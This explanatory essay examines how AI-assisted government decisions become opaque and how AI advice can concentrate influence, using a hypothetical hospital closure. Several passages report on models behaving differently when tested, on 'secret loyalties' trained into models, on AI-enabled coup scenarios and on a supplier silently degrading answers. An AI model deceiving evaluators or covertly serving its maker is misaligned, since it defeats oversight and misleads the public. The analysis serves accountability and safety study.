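# Public scrutiny of AI-assisted decisions: keeping AI from becoming an opaque oracle held by a few

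## What makes an AI-assisted decision opaque?

An AI-assisted decision is one that people or institutions make by relying on the output of an AI system. Examples include a bank rejecting a loan application because a program gave the applicant a low score, and a government closing a school after officials asked a chatbot whether to do so. The decision is opaque when people outside the institution cannot see or understand the reasons for it. Opacity raises concerns about power as well as accuracy. If nobody outside can examine the advice, whoever controls the model, words the questions and reports the answers gains influence over the outcome, even when the advice is good. The usual remedy is for the institution to disclose records of the decision, such as its question to the model, the model's version, the assumptions and the output.

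Many kinds of AI system can assist decisions. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) covers programs that score or classify people, language models that write recommendations, and agents that carry out whole sequences of decisions for an operator. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to respond to requests in text, are a confusing case because their answers often come with prose that looks like reasons.

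### One decision, step by step

A hypothetical health ministry has to save money and plans to close the emergency department at one of three hospitals: Northgate, Riverside or Hillcrest. It asks a language model which one to close.

An official begins by writing a question, or prompt, for the AI. "Which department could close with the least harm to patients?" and "Which closure saves the most while keeping every resident within 45 minutes of care?" are both reasonable prompts, but they could easily lead to different hospitals. Cofone makes the same point about medical software in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*. A program can be built to forecast what patients will cost or how much care they need, and that choice affects who is harmed by its errors. A Riverside resident who hears that "AI analysis" picked her hospital does not know which question the official asked, or whether closing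 none of the three was ever an option.

The official then supplies admission figures, a staffing report and a table of driving times. The admission figures may predate a new housing estate beside Riverside, and the driving times may assume empty roads. The model may also search the web or the ministry's files, and the final answer need not mention any of this material. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes this formally. Let S be the internal state of the system, which may include retrieved documents, tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. An observation model is a function O that determines how much of S a user sees. Under a "text-only" model, O(S) is only the text of the reply. An answer based on this year's staffing report can then look identical to one based on a report from five years ago.

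Someone also has to choose the model, and vendors update their models regularly. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases where an expert user cannot explain why the current version of a model gives output *y* for an input *x* when the previous version gave *z*. Suppose the ministry's model gave the answer Hillcrest in March and Riverside in June, with the same prompt and files. The ministry's own staff might be unable to explain the change. Outsiders would not know that the answer had changed, or whether the official had tried three models and kept the answer that suited the budget.

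The model answers "Riverside" and gives some displayed reasoning, meaning whatever account of its reasoning the user gets to see.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, describes how the model restates the request, tries approaches, checks intermediate results, abandons paths that fail, and draws on all of this text to produce the answer. The page's sample question asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In the displayed working, dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147, and dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, which divides 147 exactly, so the answer is 21. Harder questions take more text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to GPT-5.5 and related models, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word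 fragments in which such models process text.

Users of the big commercial models normally see at most a reasoning summary, a shortened or rewritten version of the chain of thought. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return it only if the customer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text from its hosted models and supplies a summary on request. In its sample response to a question about the capital of France, the summary mentions possibly adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is a single sentence naming Paris. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar default, in which developers get only the final output unless they switch on "thought summaries". Users can sometimes see the raw text from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.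 OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that run the company's open-weight model can pass it on.

So an official who reads "the model's reasoning" about Riverside is probably reading a second model's paraphrase. Even the original text may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't report what produced the answer.

The model's reply ranked Riverside narrowly ahead of Hillcrest for closure and included a caveat that the ranking depended on ambulance times. The official then reports the result to the minister in a two-page memo, which has room only for "AI analysis identifies Riverside as the preferred site for closure". The minister is now an outsider too, because she cannot tell from the memo that the margin was thin, or that the official ran the prompt several times and got Hillcrest twice.

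In the last step, the minister announces the closure, and the public cannot see how much the AI's answer influenced the decision. The answer may have been decisive, or the minister may have chosen Riverside months earlier and wanted a neutral-looking authority to cite. The institution's own label for the tool is a poor guide to its influence. Cofone recounts the case of nH Predict, which a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after hospital. The company called it a "care-support tool", but according to an investigation by the news outlet STAT, managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's predictions.

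### Oracles, and opacity to whom

A ministry that uses a model in this way is treating it as an oracle, a source of answers that its users act on without being able to check them fully. An earlier AI safety paper, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), examined the "Oracle AI", a possibly superhuman system that acts in the world only by answering questions. Here, "oracle" describes the users' position, however capable the system is. A model is closer to an ordinary adviser for a ministry whose analysts can rebuild the travel-time calculation and test the ranking. The same model is an oracle for a ministry without such analysts, and for the Riverside resident, who cannot fully check its answers whichever ministry uses it.

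Opacity is relative in the same way. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) treats it as a property of the relation between a person and a system, and complains that people who discuss the "black box" neglect to ask to whom it is black. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, everything that bears on knowing whether the result is sound). Taken strictly, that would make nearly every human decision opaque as well. Müller grants that people hardly ever know all the relevant facts, and says that we demand some degree of justification from one another (a defence by reasons, as opposed to a causal account), and demand more as the stakes rise.

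He then sorts cases by who does not know how the system reached its output. Opacity is "shallow" when the affected person does not know but the institution could find out. It is "standard" when the experts do not know either, and "deep" when no expert could remove it even after everyone's best efforts. The Riverside resident faces shallow opacity about the prompt, since someone at the ministry has a copy. She and the ministry both face at least standard opacity about what happened inside the network.

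### Burrell's three sources, and what each would need

Müller's scheme sorts opacity by whom it harms, while an older and widely used scheme sorts it by cause. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical literacy, and the complexity of machine learning itself. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, stresses that her purpose was practical, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another.

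Some opacity comes from deliberate secrecy. The ministry can refuse to release the prompt and the memo, and the vendor can refuse to describe how it built and tested the model. In the best-known example, described in Chesterman's *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020), a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, citing among other things a high risk score from a program called COMPAS. The developer regarded the algorithm as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how it had arrived at the score. Commercial secrecy is also one reason developers hide chains of thought. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for withholding the raw text. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on that text.

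Overcoming secrecy requires someone with the power to compel disclosure. Chesterman points to court orders; Rost adds audit access and exceptions to trade-secret law for reviews in the public interest. These measures are simple in concept but often politically difficult because, as *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) observes, companies and governments have clear interests in keeping things as they are. Some secrecy may also be justified. Cofone and Strandburg identify two standard excuses for it, trade secrecy and the fear that people will game a system once they know its rules. They accept that both can have merit, but argue that nobody should take them at face value from an institution that benefits from the secrecy.

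Suppose the ministry gives in and publishes everything, including a sixty-page annex on the modelling of travel times. Most residents still cannot follow it because they lack technical literacy, which a court order cannot fix. *The Tyranny of Data?* suggests stronger education in computational thinking and independent experts to advise those whom the decision affects. Teaching a population to read statistical models takes a generation, so in practice people depend on expert intermediaries, who interpret technical information for officials or the public. Cofone notes that overseers need this help as much as residents do, since otherwise they may defer to a technical authority that they cannot evaluate.

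Complexity can keep a decision opaque even after the documents are public and experts have read them. A language model relies on patterns it formed from data rather than rules a programmer wrote. These patterns are stored in an enormous number of numerical parameters whose joint effect does not resemble human reasoning. The vendor's engineers could publish every parameter and still be unable to explain why the output was "Riverside". Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its own programmers could not explain. Complexity overlaps somewhat with the other sources of opacity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a competent person may be able to understand a machine in principle but fail in practice, purely because it has too many connections for anyone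 to inspect.

The literature is divided on how to remedy complexity. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) proposes building systems that can explain themselves, which it expects to help with technical illiteracy too. *The Tyranny of Data?* proposes switching to simpler models that people can interpret, though these may be less accurate. Chesterman leaves three possibilities open: new forms of explanation, acceptance that some machine-made decisions have none, or a rule that machines should not make certain decisions at all. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests what an institution can do when nobody can explain an individual decision. It can still publish stable principles about what the model is for and what it will not do, send short letters of reasons in plain language, and give people a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. These measures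 make the institution answerable for how it uses the model, although the model itself remains opaque.

I think the six steps show that complexity accounts for less of the opacity in the hospital case than the phrase "black box" suggests.

The prompt, the documents, the model's version, the discarded attempts and the memo are ordinary records, most of them in plain language. Only the step from prompt to answer happens inside the neural network. Even for that step, engineers can describe what data went in, how often the system errs and how they tested it, as Cofone says of complex systems generally.

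Burrell's list may be too short for the most capable systems. Rost adds several forms of opacity, and disclosure does not fix two of them. First, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it does in use, so an honest record of the test misleads. Second, the company that built the model may also design the tests, run them and interpret the results. Even if the ministry published those results in full, the public would still have no outside judgement of the model.

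### Seeing, trusting, checking and understanding

Suppose the ministry does publish the reasoning summary for Riverside. Four people in the town might respond to it in four ways.

- **Seeing:** a resident opens the ministry's website and reads that Riverside treats the fewest serious cases. She now has the stated reasons in front of her.
- **Trusting:** her neighbour accepts the decision because the ministry was right about the last closure. He never opens the page.
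- **Checking:** a retired ambulance driver makes the trip to Northgate at five in the afternoon. It takes 50 minutes, and the summary has 25.
- **Understanding:** a nurse works out that the ranking hangs on counting serious cases only, and that a count of all cases would have put Hillcrest first for closure.

Any of these can occur without the others. The driver has caught an error without knowing how much driving times mattered to the answer. The neighbour's trust may be well placed, but he has no way to tell. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a clinician who has access to the documentation for a software update but no realistic chance of reading it during acute care. They add that even available and technically adequate information can be too detailed, abstract or technical for its reader to take in.

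Seeing an AI's reasoning is sometimes almost enough to check it. Anyone who can do long division can confirm that 21 divides both 1071 and 462, and can redo each line of the working. But readers can't check a sentence such as "Riverside's patients have good alternatives nearby" from the text alone, because its truth depends on roads, beds and staff that the text doesn't describe.

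## How could AI advice concentrate influence in a few hands, and would wider access prevent it?

A Riverside resident who cannot check whether patients have good alternatives nearby has to rely on what others say, so influence over the closure passes to the people whose answers are accepted. With AI advice, these may be the people who have a stronger model than everyone else, who choose what to ask it, who report its answers, or who supply or trained it. One person can hold several of these positions, and most of them give influence even when the model is only moderately good.

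### Exclusive and early access

An institution with a stronger model can get better answers than its critics and overseers can. Some gap exists by default, because developers run new models internally before they sell them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches how advanced AI could change society, put this delay at months and gave reasons to expect access to narrow further. Rising training costs could leave fewer leading developers, and governments might merge the remaining projects for security. Most of a developer's employees might lose access to the strongest systems on safety grounds, or lose their jobs to AI, while the chief executive could still demand unrestricted use.

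Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argued in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that money could widen the gap in understanding. A billionaire who wants to investigate something complicated today has to hire people, who work at human speed, but the same money could soon buy millions of copies of a fast AI system. Hadshar expects the best systems to stay proprietary or state-owned. People who rely on public models would then understand events later and less well, even if those models were good.

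Access to hardware is even more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Someone who downloads an open-weight model for free still needs chips to run it, and many more to run a thousand copies.

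### Choosing the question and reporting the answer

The official in the hospital ministry could have got a different answer by wording the prompt differently. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, tested how much wording matters, using prompts like those officials might write. In one test, described in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a policy analyst asks a model to answer emails from two German politicians' offices about regulating AI. Both offices ask what the evidence most strongly supports and want uncertainties acknowledged. The model's answer to the centre-left office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while its answer to the centre-right office was that the evidence favoured caution about regulation. It gave both answers with medium confidence.

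The two emails differed in both the names and the worries they expressed, so this test cannot show which difference changed the answer. In another test, AlgorithmWatch gave a model an argument for nuclear power and varied only the organisation credited with it. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when it was credited to an economics institute at ETH Zurich and 0.58 when it was credited to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated the mismatch between source and argument as a weakness. Many people would reason the other way, since an argument that persuades its usual opponents may be unusually good. These were small tests, and AlgorithmWatch found other cases in which similar changes had no such effect. They show that context can reverse an assessment of evidence, but not how often it does.

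An official who wants a certain answer can therefore keep adding context until the AI gives it, without falsifying anything. Even without meaning to, she may get her own party's view back, presented as evidence.

She is also usually the only person who sees the reply. In the hospital case, the minister read a memo that left out the narrow margin. Others may never learn that someone consulted a model at all. AlgorithmWatch recounts that Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his official prompts under freedom-of-information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

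### A committee of nine

A calculation shows how much influence a private adviser can give. Suppose the ministry appoints nine people to choose between closing Riverside and closing Hillcrest. One choice is better, and each member independently picks it 60% of the time. A majority vote then picks the better option 73% of the time. The group is right more often than any one member because their errors partly cancel out, a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

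Now one member gets an AI system and becomes right 90% of the time. If everyone keeps one vote, the committee's accuracy rises to 80%. It can do better by giving the more accurate member a heavier vote, and probability theory supplies the best weight. Suppose the two options look equally likely at the start. A vote from someone who is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds in favour of that person's choice by *p*/(1 − *p*). That is 9 for the member with the AI and 1.5 for each of the others. Independent votes multiply together, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each vote should carry the weight

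*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which is 2.20 for the member with the AI and 0.41 for each colleague.

At least seven of the eight colleagues must disagree with the AI-equipped member to overrule that member. If six disagree and two agree, the net opposition is four votes, worth 1.62, which is less than the member's 2.20. If seven disagree and one agrees, the net opposition is six votes, worth 2.43, which is enough.

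With these weights, the committee is right 90.3% of the time. The AI-equipped member alone would be right 90% of the time, so the other eight members add only 0.3 percentage points. They overrule the AI-equipped member in fewer than two votes out of a hundred. Nobody seized this influence, and every member who wants the better hospital to stay open has a good reason to accept the arrangement.

A problem arises if the member misreports the AI's answer. If the AI correctly picks Hillcrest for closure and the member announces Riverside, the false report prevails 89% of the time. The committee avoids the error only if at least seven of the other eight members independently favour Hillcrest.

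The colleagues might not notice a deliberate error afterwards, even if they eventually learned which choice had been better. Over twenty decisions, an honest member with this AI makes two errors on average, and three or more about a third of the time, so a single deliberate one would look like bad luck. The committee is just as exposed if the member is sincere but the prompt was slanted or the driving times were out of date.

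In a real committee, unlike this one, members talk to each other and can ask for reasons. They also need some basis for the 90% figure. Nobody has a long record of right and wrong answers about hospital closures, so in practice the heavier vote might rest on the model's reputation for other tasks. The result also depends on the size of the gap in accuracy. If the AI made its user right only 75% of the time, six dissenters would be enough to outweigh that user.

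### Suppliers, and models that favour their makers

An institution that relies on one supplier gives influence to whoever can change or withdraw the service. Governments change suppliers often, but they tend to end up with the same few companies. AlgorithmWatch describes Redbox, an in-house chatbot for British officials, which had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft had made its own chatbot freely available to many departments. Redbox was itself built on commercial models, including OpenAI's.

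A dispute in the United States shows that AI suppliers and their customers can each put pressure on the other. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company had sought to exclude two uses of its Claude models, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defence and intelligence agencies had reportedly been using the models for intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Defense Department could do without Anthropic because by May it had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies on its classified systems. A small health ministry with one contract and no engineers would find it much harder to refuse its supplier's terms.

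Suppliers can also alter the advice without telling the user. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently degrade some answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. It reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects less to the decision itself than to the company's assumption that it had the right to make it.

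A developer could go further and train a model to favour the developer's interests in general. This could also happen by accident, if nobody thought about how the training might skew the model's advice. Forethought calls the deliberate version a "secret loyalty", in which a system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. In April 2025, Forethought judged that researchers had so far trained only basic, easily discovered deception into models, and that slipping a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult. It expected both to change as AI systems took over more of the work of building AI, because fewer people would be watching that work. Outside auditors might also have weaker tools than the developer, or too little access to the model and its training data.

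A slanted adviser would not have to be wrong often. In the committee of nine, it could slant its answer to the one question its maker cared about and answer every other question as well as possible.

### From influence to control

Forethought's report connects these mechanisms to a much larger danger, the seizure of a state by a small group or a single person. Even dictators need other people, and soldiers can refuse orders, civil servants can delay, and workers can strike. The report argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to one leader. AI systems used in armies and ministries could also have secret loyalties, and a few people could gain exclusive use of superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Forethought argues that each of these would make the others easier to obtain. For example, a leader with a uniquely good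 AI strategist could use its advice to get loyal systems adopted. The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in these fields, which Forethought considers plausible within five to ten years.

Hadshar describes a less military scenario in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile of the problem for people choosing careers. She expects outright power grabs to combine with two slower processes. Automation could make a few companies or countries so rich that they no longer depend on voters or workers. At the same time, most people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, which she calls epistemic interference. This could result from secrecy, the speed of change, deliberate manipulation, or AI advisers whose answers favour the companies that built them.

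Her illustrative scenario is mostly about advice. An invented company, Apex AI, wins three of the nine seats on a council that oversees all American AI development, and it also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, economic models produced for the council predict a collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the AI companies' executives are strong enough to take over openly but don't need to, because their systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches the other members.

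Both works offer arguments and scenarios but report no case in which this has happened. Hadshar calls epistemic interference the least studied of her three processes and doubts that it would be enough by itself. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, mentioned research suggesting that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources and are hard to persuade of falsehoods. Qureshi added that people would surely distrust what a chatbot told them about its own maker. Hadshar replied that the volume and pace of information will force people to use AI to filter it, and that the habits of journalists and the Supreme Court may matter more than the general public's. She said that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only the moderate kind of concentration that already exists.

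Much of the disagreement is about how far the best-equipped group would pull ahead, and for how long. The scenario is much more plausible if automated AI research gives one developer a large and lasting lead, whereas voters, courts and rival companies have a better chance of noticing and responding if competitors catch up within months.

### Who got access in 2026

In the United States, early access to strong models became a matter of government policy in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also calls for a voluntary framework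 under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Nothing in the order may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 and calls the measure a chaotic ban on its use by foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again the next day.

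Meanwhile, OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 model. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, and the public had to wait until officials approved a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its product will treat a request as an order. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Critics on the right also worry about the government's discretion. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a senior official on the White House's AI task force,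 warned that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

Outsiders have had little information for judging how the government uses this discretion. In June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main unit for testing AI models, to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In August, the administration completed the voluntary framework and briefed a handful of companies on it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the administration told them it would not release the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that no rule requires the government or the companies to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took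 place.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. On 30 October the government told the group it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the seven-page framework itself among them.

Some of this secrecy has an obvious purpose, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* acknowledges this but argues that publishing the definition of a covered model or the general evaluation criteria carries no such danger. Who the trusted partners are matters most for the concentration of influence. Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats.

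That example is hypothetical, and the order describes the partners' purpose as securing critical infrastructure. But the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model before the public gets it, and outsiders cannot rule the example out without knowing who the partners are. Government oversight makes it harder for a company to abuse its position but easier for officials to abuse theirs, a trade-off that Hadshar's profile anticipates.

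Companies also have models that they have not released to anyone. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the US government first and were withholding the details.

### Why the gap may matter less, and why some gap may be right

More than a billion people use AI, and the best open-weight models are months behind the leading closed ones. Residents who oppose the Riverside closure can put the published figures into a model nearly as good as the ministry's. In the committee of nine, giving the other eight members slightly weaker AI systems restores most of the balance. Suppose each of the eight is then right 85% of the time, with independent errors. Under the best vote weights, five of them can overrule the member who is right 90% of the time.

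Institutions can also limit a strong adviser's influence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. The committee illustrates one way this can happen. When each member has one vote, the member with the only AI decides the outcome only when the other eight split evenly, which happens 23% of the time. Under the optimal weights, the same member with the same AI prevails in 98% of votes, and most of that difference comes from the voting rule.

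If the committee keeps the old rule, however, it is right 80% of the time instead of 90%. An institution under pressure to perform may abandon the rule, or its members may start copying their best-informed colleague. Slow institutional change also doesn't limit the influence of an official who already controls the prompt and the memo, because that influence doesn't depend on a lead in capability.

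Restricted access can prevent serious harm. CBS News reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons. In her profile, Hadshar grants that if only one developer had dangerous capabilities, catastrophic misuse would be less likely and the developer would feel less competitive pressure to neglect safety. But she argues that regulation and international coordination can reduce the same risks, and that a race to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless.

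Forethought proposes different access rules for different AI capabilities. It would withhold military capabilities from the public and have several government bodies oversee them, and it would give hacking capabilities first to the people who defend critical systems. It would normally share strategic and analytical capabilities widely. Even when a capability is too dangerous to release publicly, it recommends giving several independent groups access, such as auditors and legislators from all major parties, so that no one actor has sole control of it.

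This division seems right for AI advice, because the danger of biological weapons is a poor reason to deny residents help with travel times and staffing tables. But one general-purpose model may be able to help with both. A developer can release a version with fewer dangerous abilities, but the export controls of June 2026 removed the public version of Anthropic's model as well as the other one. Konwinski also defends openness on safety grounds, arguing that fields such as aviation and medicine improved because many people could find and report mistakes. He proposes a publicly supported research commons with its own computing power, but concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories.

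### Would giving everyone an adviser solve the problem?

Suppose each of a committee's nine members gets an AI adviser that is right 90% of the time. If the advisers' errors are independent, a majority vote is right 99.9% of the time. If the advisers are copies of one model that give the same answer to the same question, they are all wrong on the same questions, and the majority is right only 90% of the time. The unanimous votes will also make the committee more confident than it was without the advisers.

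Most real cases fall in between. Suppose that half of each adviser's errors come from questions that all nine get wrong, and the other half are independent. The majority is then right 95% of the time. Adding more advisers of the same kind can't raise that figure, because a vote can't correct an error they all share.

Models from different companies share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different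 companies and architectures.

Goel and colleagues similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes overlapped more as the models became more capable, even after allowing for the agreement that chance and high accuracy would produce.

Both studies tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, mostly on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Some of the overlap in errors may come from the tests, since good models will all appear to make the same mistake when the official answer is wrong. The 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so a committee can't use it to estimate how often two AI advisers will fail together. The trend is still bad news for anyone who hopes to check one leading model with another, because the best models' remaining errors may be the ones they share.

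The tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025 suggest how this could happen in government. Observers worked out a formula that produced the published rates, and AlgorithmWatch reports that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, along with warnings that it was very simplistic. Nobody has proved that officials got the formula from a chatbot. But if an official had, and had then asked a second chatbot for another opinion, its answer would have seemed to confirm the first.

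Similar prompts can produce the same effect. If officials in five departments all learn to write prompts from one training course, their reports may agree because they asked similar questions. Two agencies with differently branded assistants may also be using the same underlying model. Switzerland's GovGPT, for example, runs on Meta's open Llama model.

Wider access to one company's model can increase that company's influence. In Hadshar's scenario, citizens ask their AI advisers about the Apex merger. Most of those advisers are weaker versions of models built by the two merging companies, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy critical systems from several independent developers, which would also let the systems monitor one another. How well this protects against concentrated influence depends on how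 independent the developers are.

Even identical copies of a model make it harder to lie about what the model answered. If all nine committee members can give the same model the same question and files, any colleague could catch a member who announces "Riverside" after the AI picked Hillcrest. The committee is still wrong 10% of the time, but it no longer depends on one person's report. Residents could check the ministry's memo the same way, although they have no vote on the closure and would need the official's exact prompt, the files and the version of the model.

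## What would outsiders need to see in order to check AI advice?

To judge the answer, Riverside residents would need to know the assumptions behind it and how well the model handles such questions, even if they could repeat the ministry's query exactly. AlgorithmWatch found that guidelines for civil servants commonly ask for AI use to be visible, but rarely specify whether that means disclosing the prompts, the outputs, the changes officials made or the reasoning. It warns that visibility can then mean no more than ticking a box to say whether anyone used AI.

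The table lists eight things the ministry could publish about the Riverside closure.

| What the ministry publishes | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| That it used AI | A false claim that staff did the analysis | Any flaw in the advice itself |
| The model and its version | Use of an outdated model; an answer that changed after an update | A slanted question; old data |
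| The prompt and the supplied documents | A slanted question; a missing option; a five-year-old staffing report | False beliefs the model picked up in training |
| The assumptions and data | A wrong travel time; a count that leaves out most patients | Assumptions nobody wrote down |
| The output, with any discarded runs | A memo that misreports the answer; an official who kept the convenient reply | A mistake that every run repeats |
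| The displayed reasoning | Bad arithmetic; a conclusion that doesn't follow | Influences on the answer that the text omits |
| Test results for this kind of question | A model that often gets such questions wrong | A mistake in this particular case |
| How the decision departed from the advice | A minister who cites the advice but did something else | Whether she had made up her mind beforehand |

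Outsiders have occasionally obtained prompts. AlgorithmWatch recounts that *New Scientist* used a freedom-of-information request to get the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. The seven prompts included a question about why small and medium businesses were slow to adopt AI. The prompts show what Kyle wanted to know, but not what he did with the replies. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

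Outsiders may need more than the opening prompt if the official went on to argue with the model. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tested three small models that gave the same answer to a repeated question more than 99% of the time. The researchers then gave feedback on the answers, wording each kind in three ways. When the feedback suggested the correct answer, one model reacted the same way to all three wordings on only 7.8% of questions. Another was much steadier under most kinds of feedback. An official's objections can matter as much as her question, so the ministry should publish the whole conversation.

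Outsiders can expose a bad tool by testing its results, even if its workings stay secret. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica tested COMPAS, the program whose risk score Eric Loomis could not examine, by comparing its scores with what defendants did over the following two years. Harris (2025) recounts in *AI in Government & what happens without explainability* that the program's predictions of reoffending were right 61% of the time, but its predictions of violent reoffending were right only 20% of the time. Harris points out that the investigation relied on defined data and reproducible outcomes, which general-purpose AI rarely offers.

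Advice on hospital closures is harder to test than risk scores. Closures are rare, and nobody observes what would have happened if the ministry had closed the other department. The ministry could test the model on past closures, but the model's training data may include the results.

### A disclosure for Riverside

A short disclosure could look like this, with invented figures.

> The ministry asked a language model which of three emergency departments it could close with the least harm to patients. The prompt, the files, the model's version and all seven replies are on our website. Five replies recommended closing Riverside and two recommended Hillcrest. The comparison assumes that harm equals the number of serious cases a year multiplied by the extra minutes each patient would spend in an ambulance. It also assumes that ambulance journeys now take 10 minutes, and would take 25 minutes for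 Riverside or Northgate patients and 24 minutes for Hillcrest patients if their department closed. Finally, it assumes that Riverside treats 4,000 serious cases a year, Hillcrest 4,500 and Northgate 9,000. The minister accepted the recommendation to close Riverside.

Residents can now redo the calculation. Closing Riverside adds 15 minutes to 4,000 journeys, or 60,000 patient-minutes a year. Closing Hillcrest adds 14 minutes to 4,500 journeys, or 63,000. Closing Northgate adds 135,000, so the choice is between Riverside and Hillcrest.

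If a fifth of journeys from Riverside take 50 minutes, as the retired ambulance driver's did, and the rest take 25, the average is 30 minutes. The total for Riverside then rises to 80,000, and the recommendation changes to Hillcrest. Any average above 25 minutes and 45 seconds would change the recommendation.

But the road from Hillcrest may have a rush hour too. If a fifth of its journeys also take twice as long, Hillcrest's total rises to 84,600 and Riverside is again the department to close.

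| Change to the assumptions | Total for Riverside | Total for Hillcrest | Department to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 63,000 | Riverside |
| Rush hour on the Riverside road only | 80,000 | 63,000 | Hillcrest |
| Rush hour on both roads | 80,000 | 84,600 | Riverside |
| 300 more serious cases at Riverside, from the new housing estate | 64,500 | 63,000 | Hillcrest |

A campaigner for Riverside would naturally stop after the second row, while a campaigner for Hillcrest would insist on including the third. The disclosure lets both see that their argument depends on traffic and the new estate, which they can measure, though it doesn't settle who is right.

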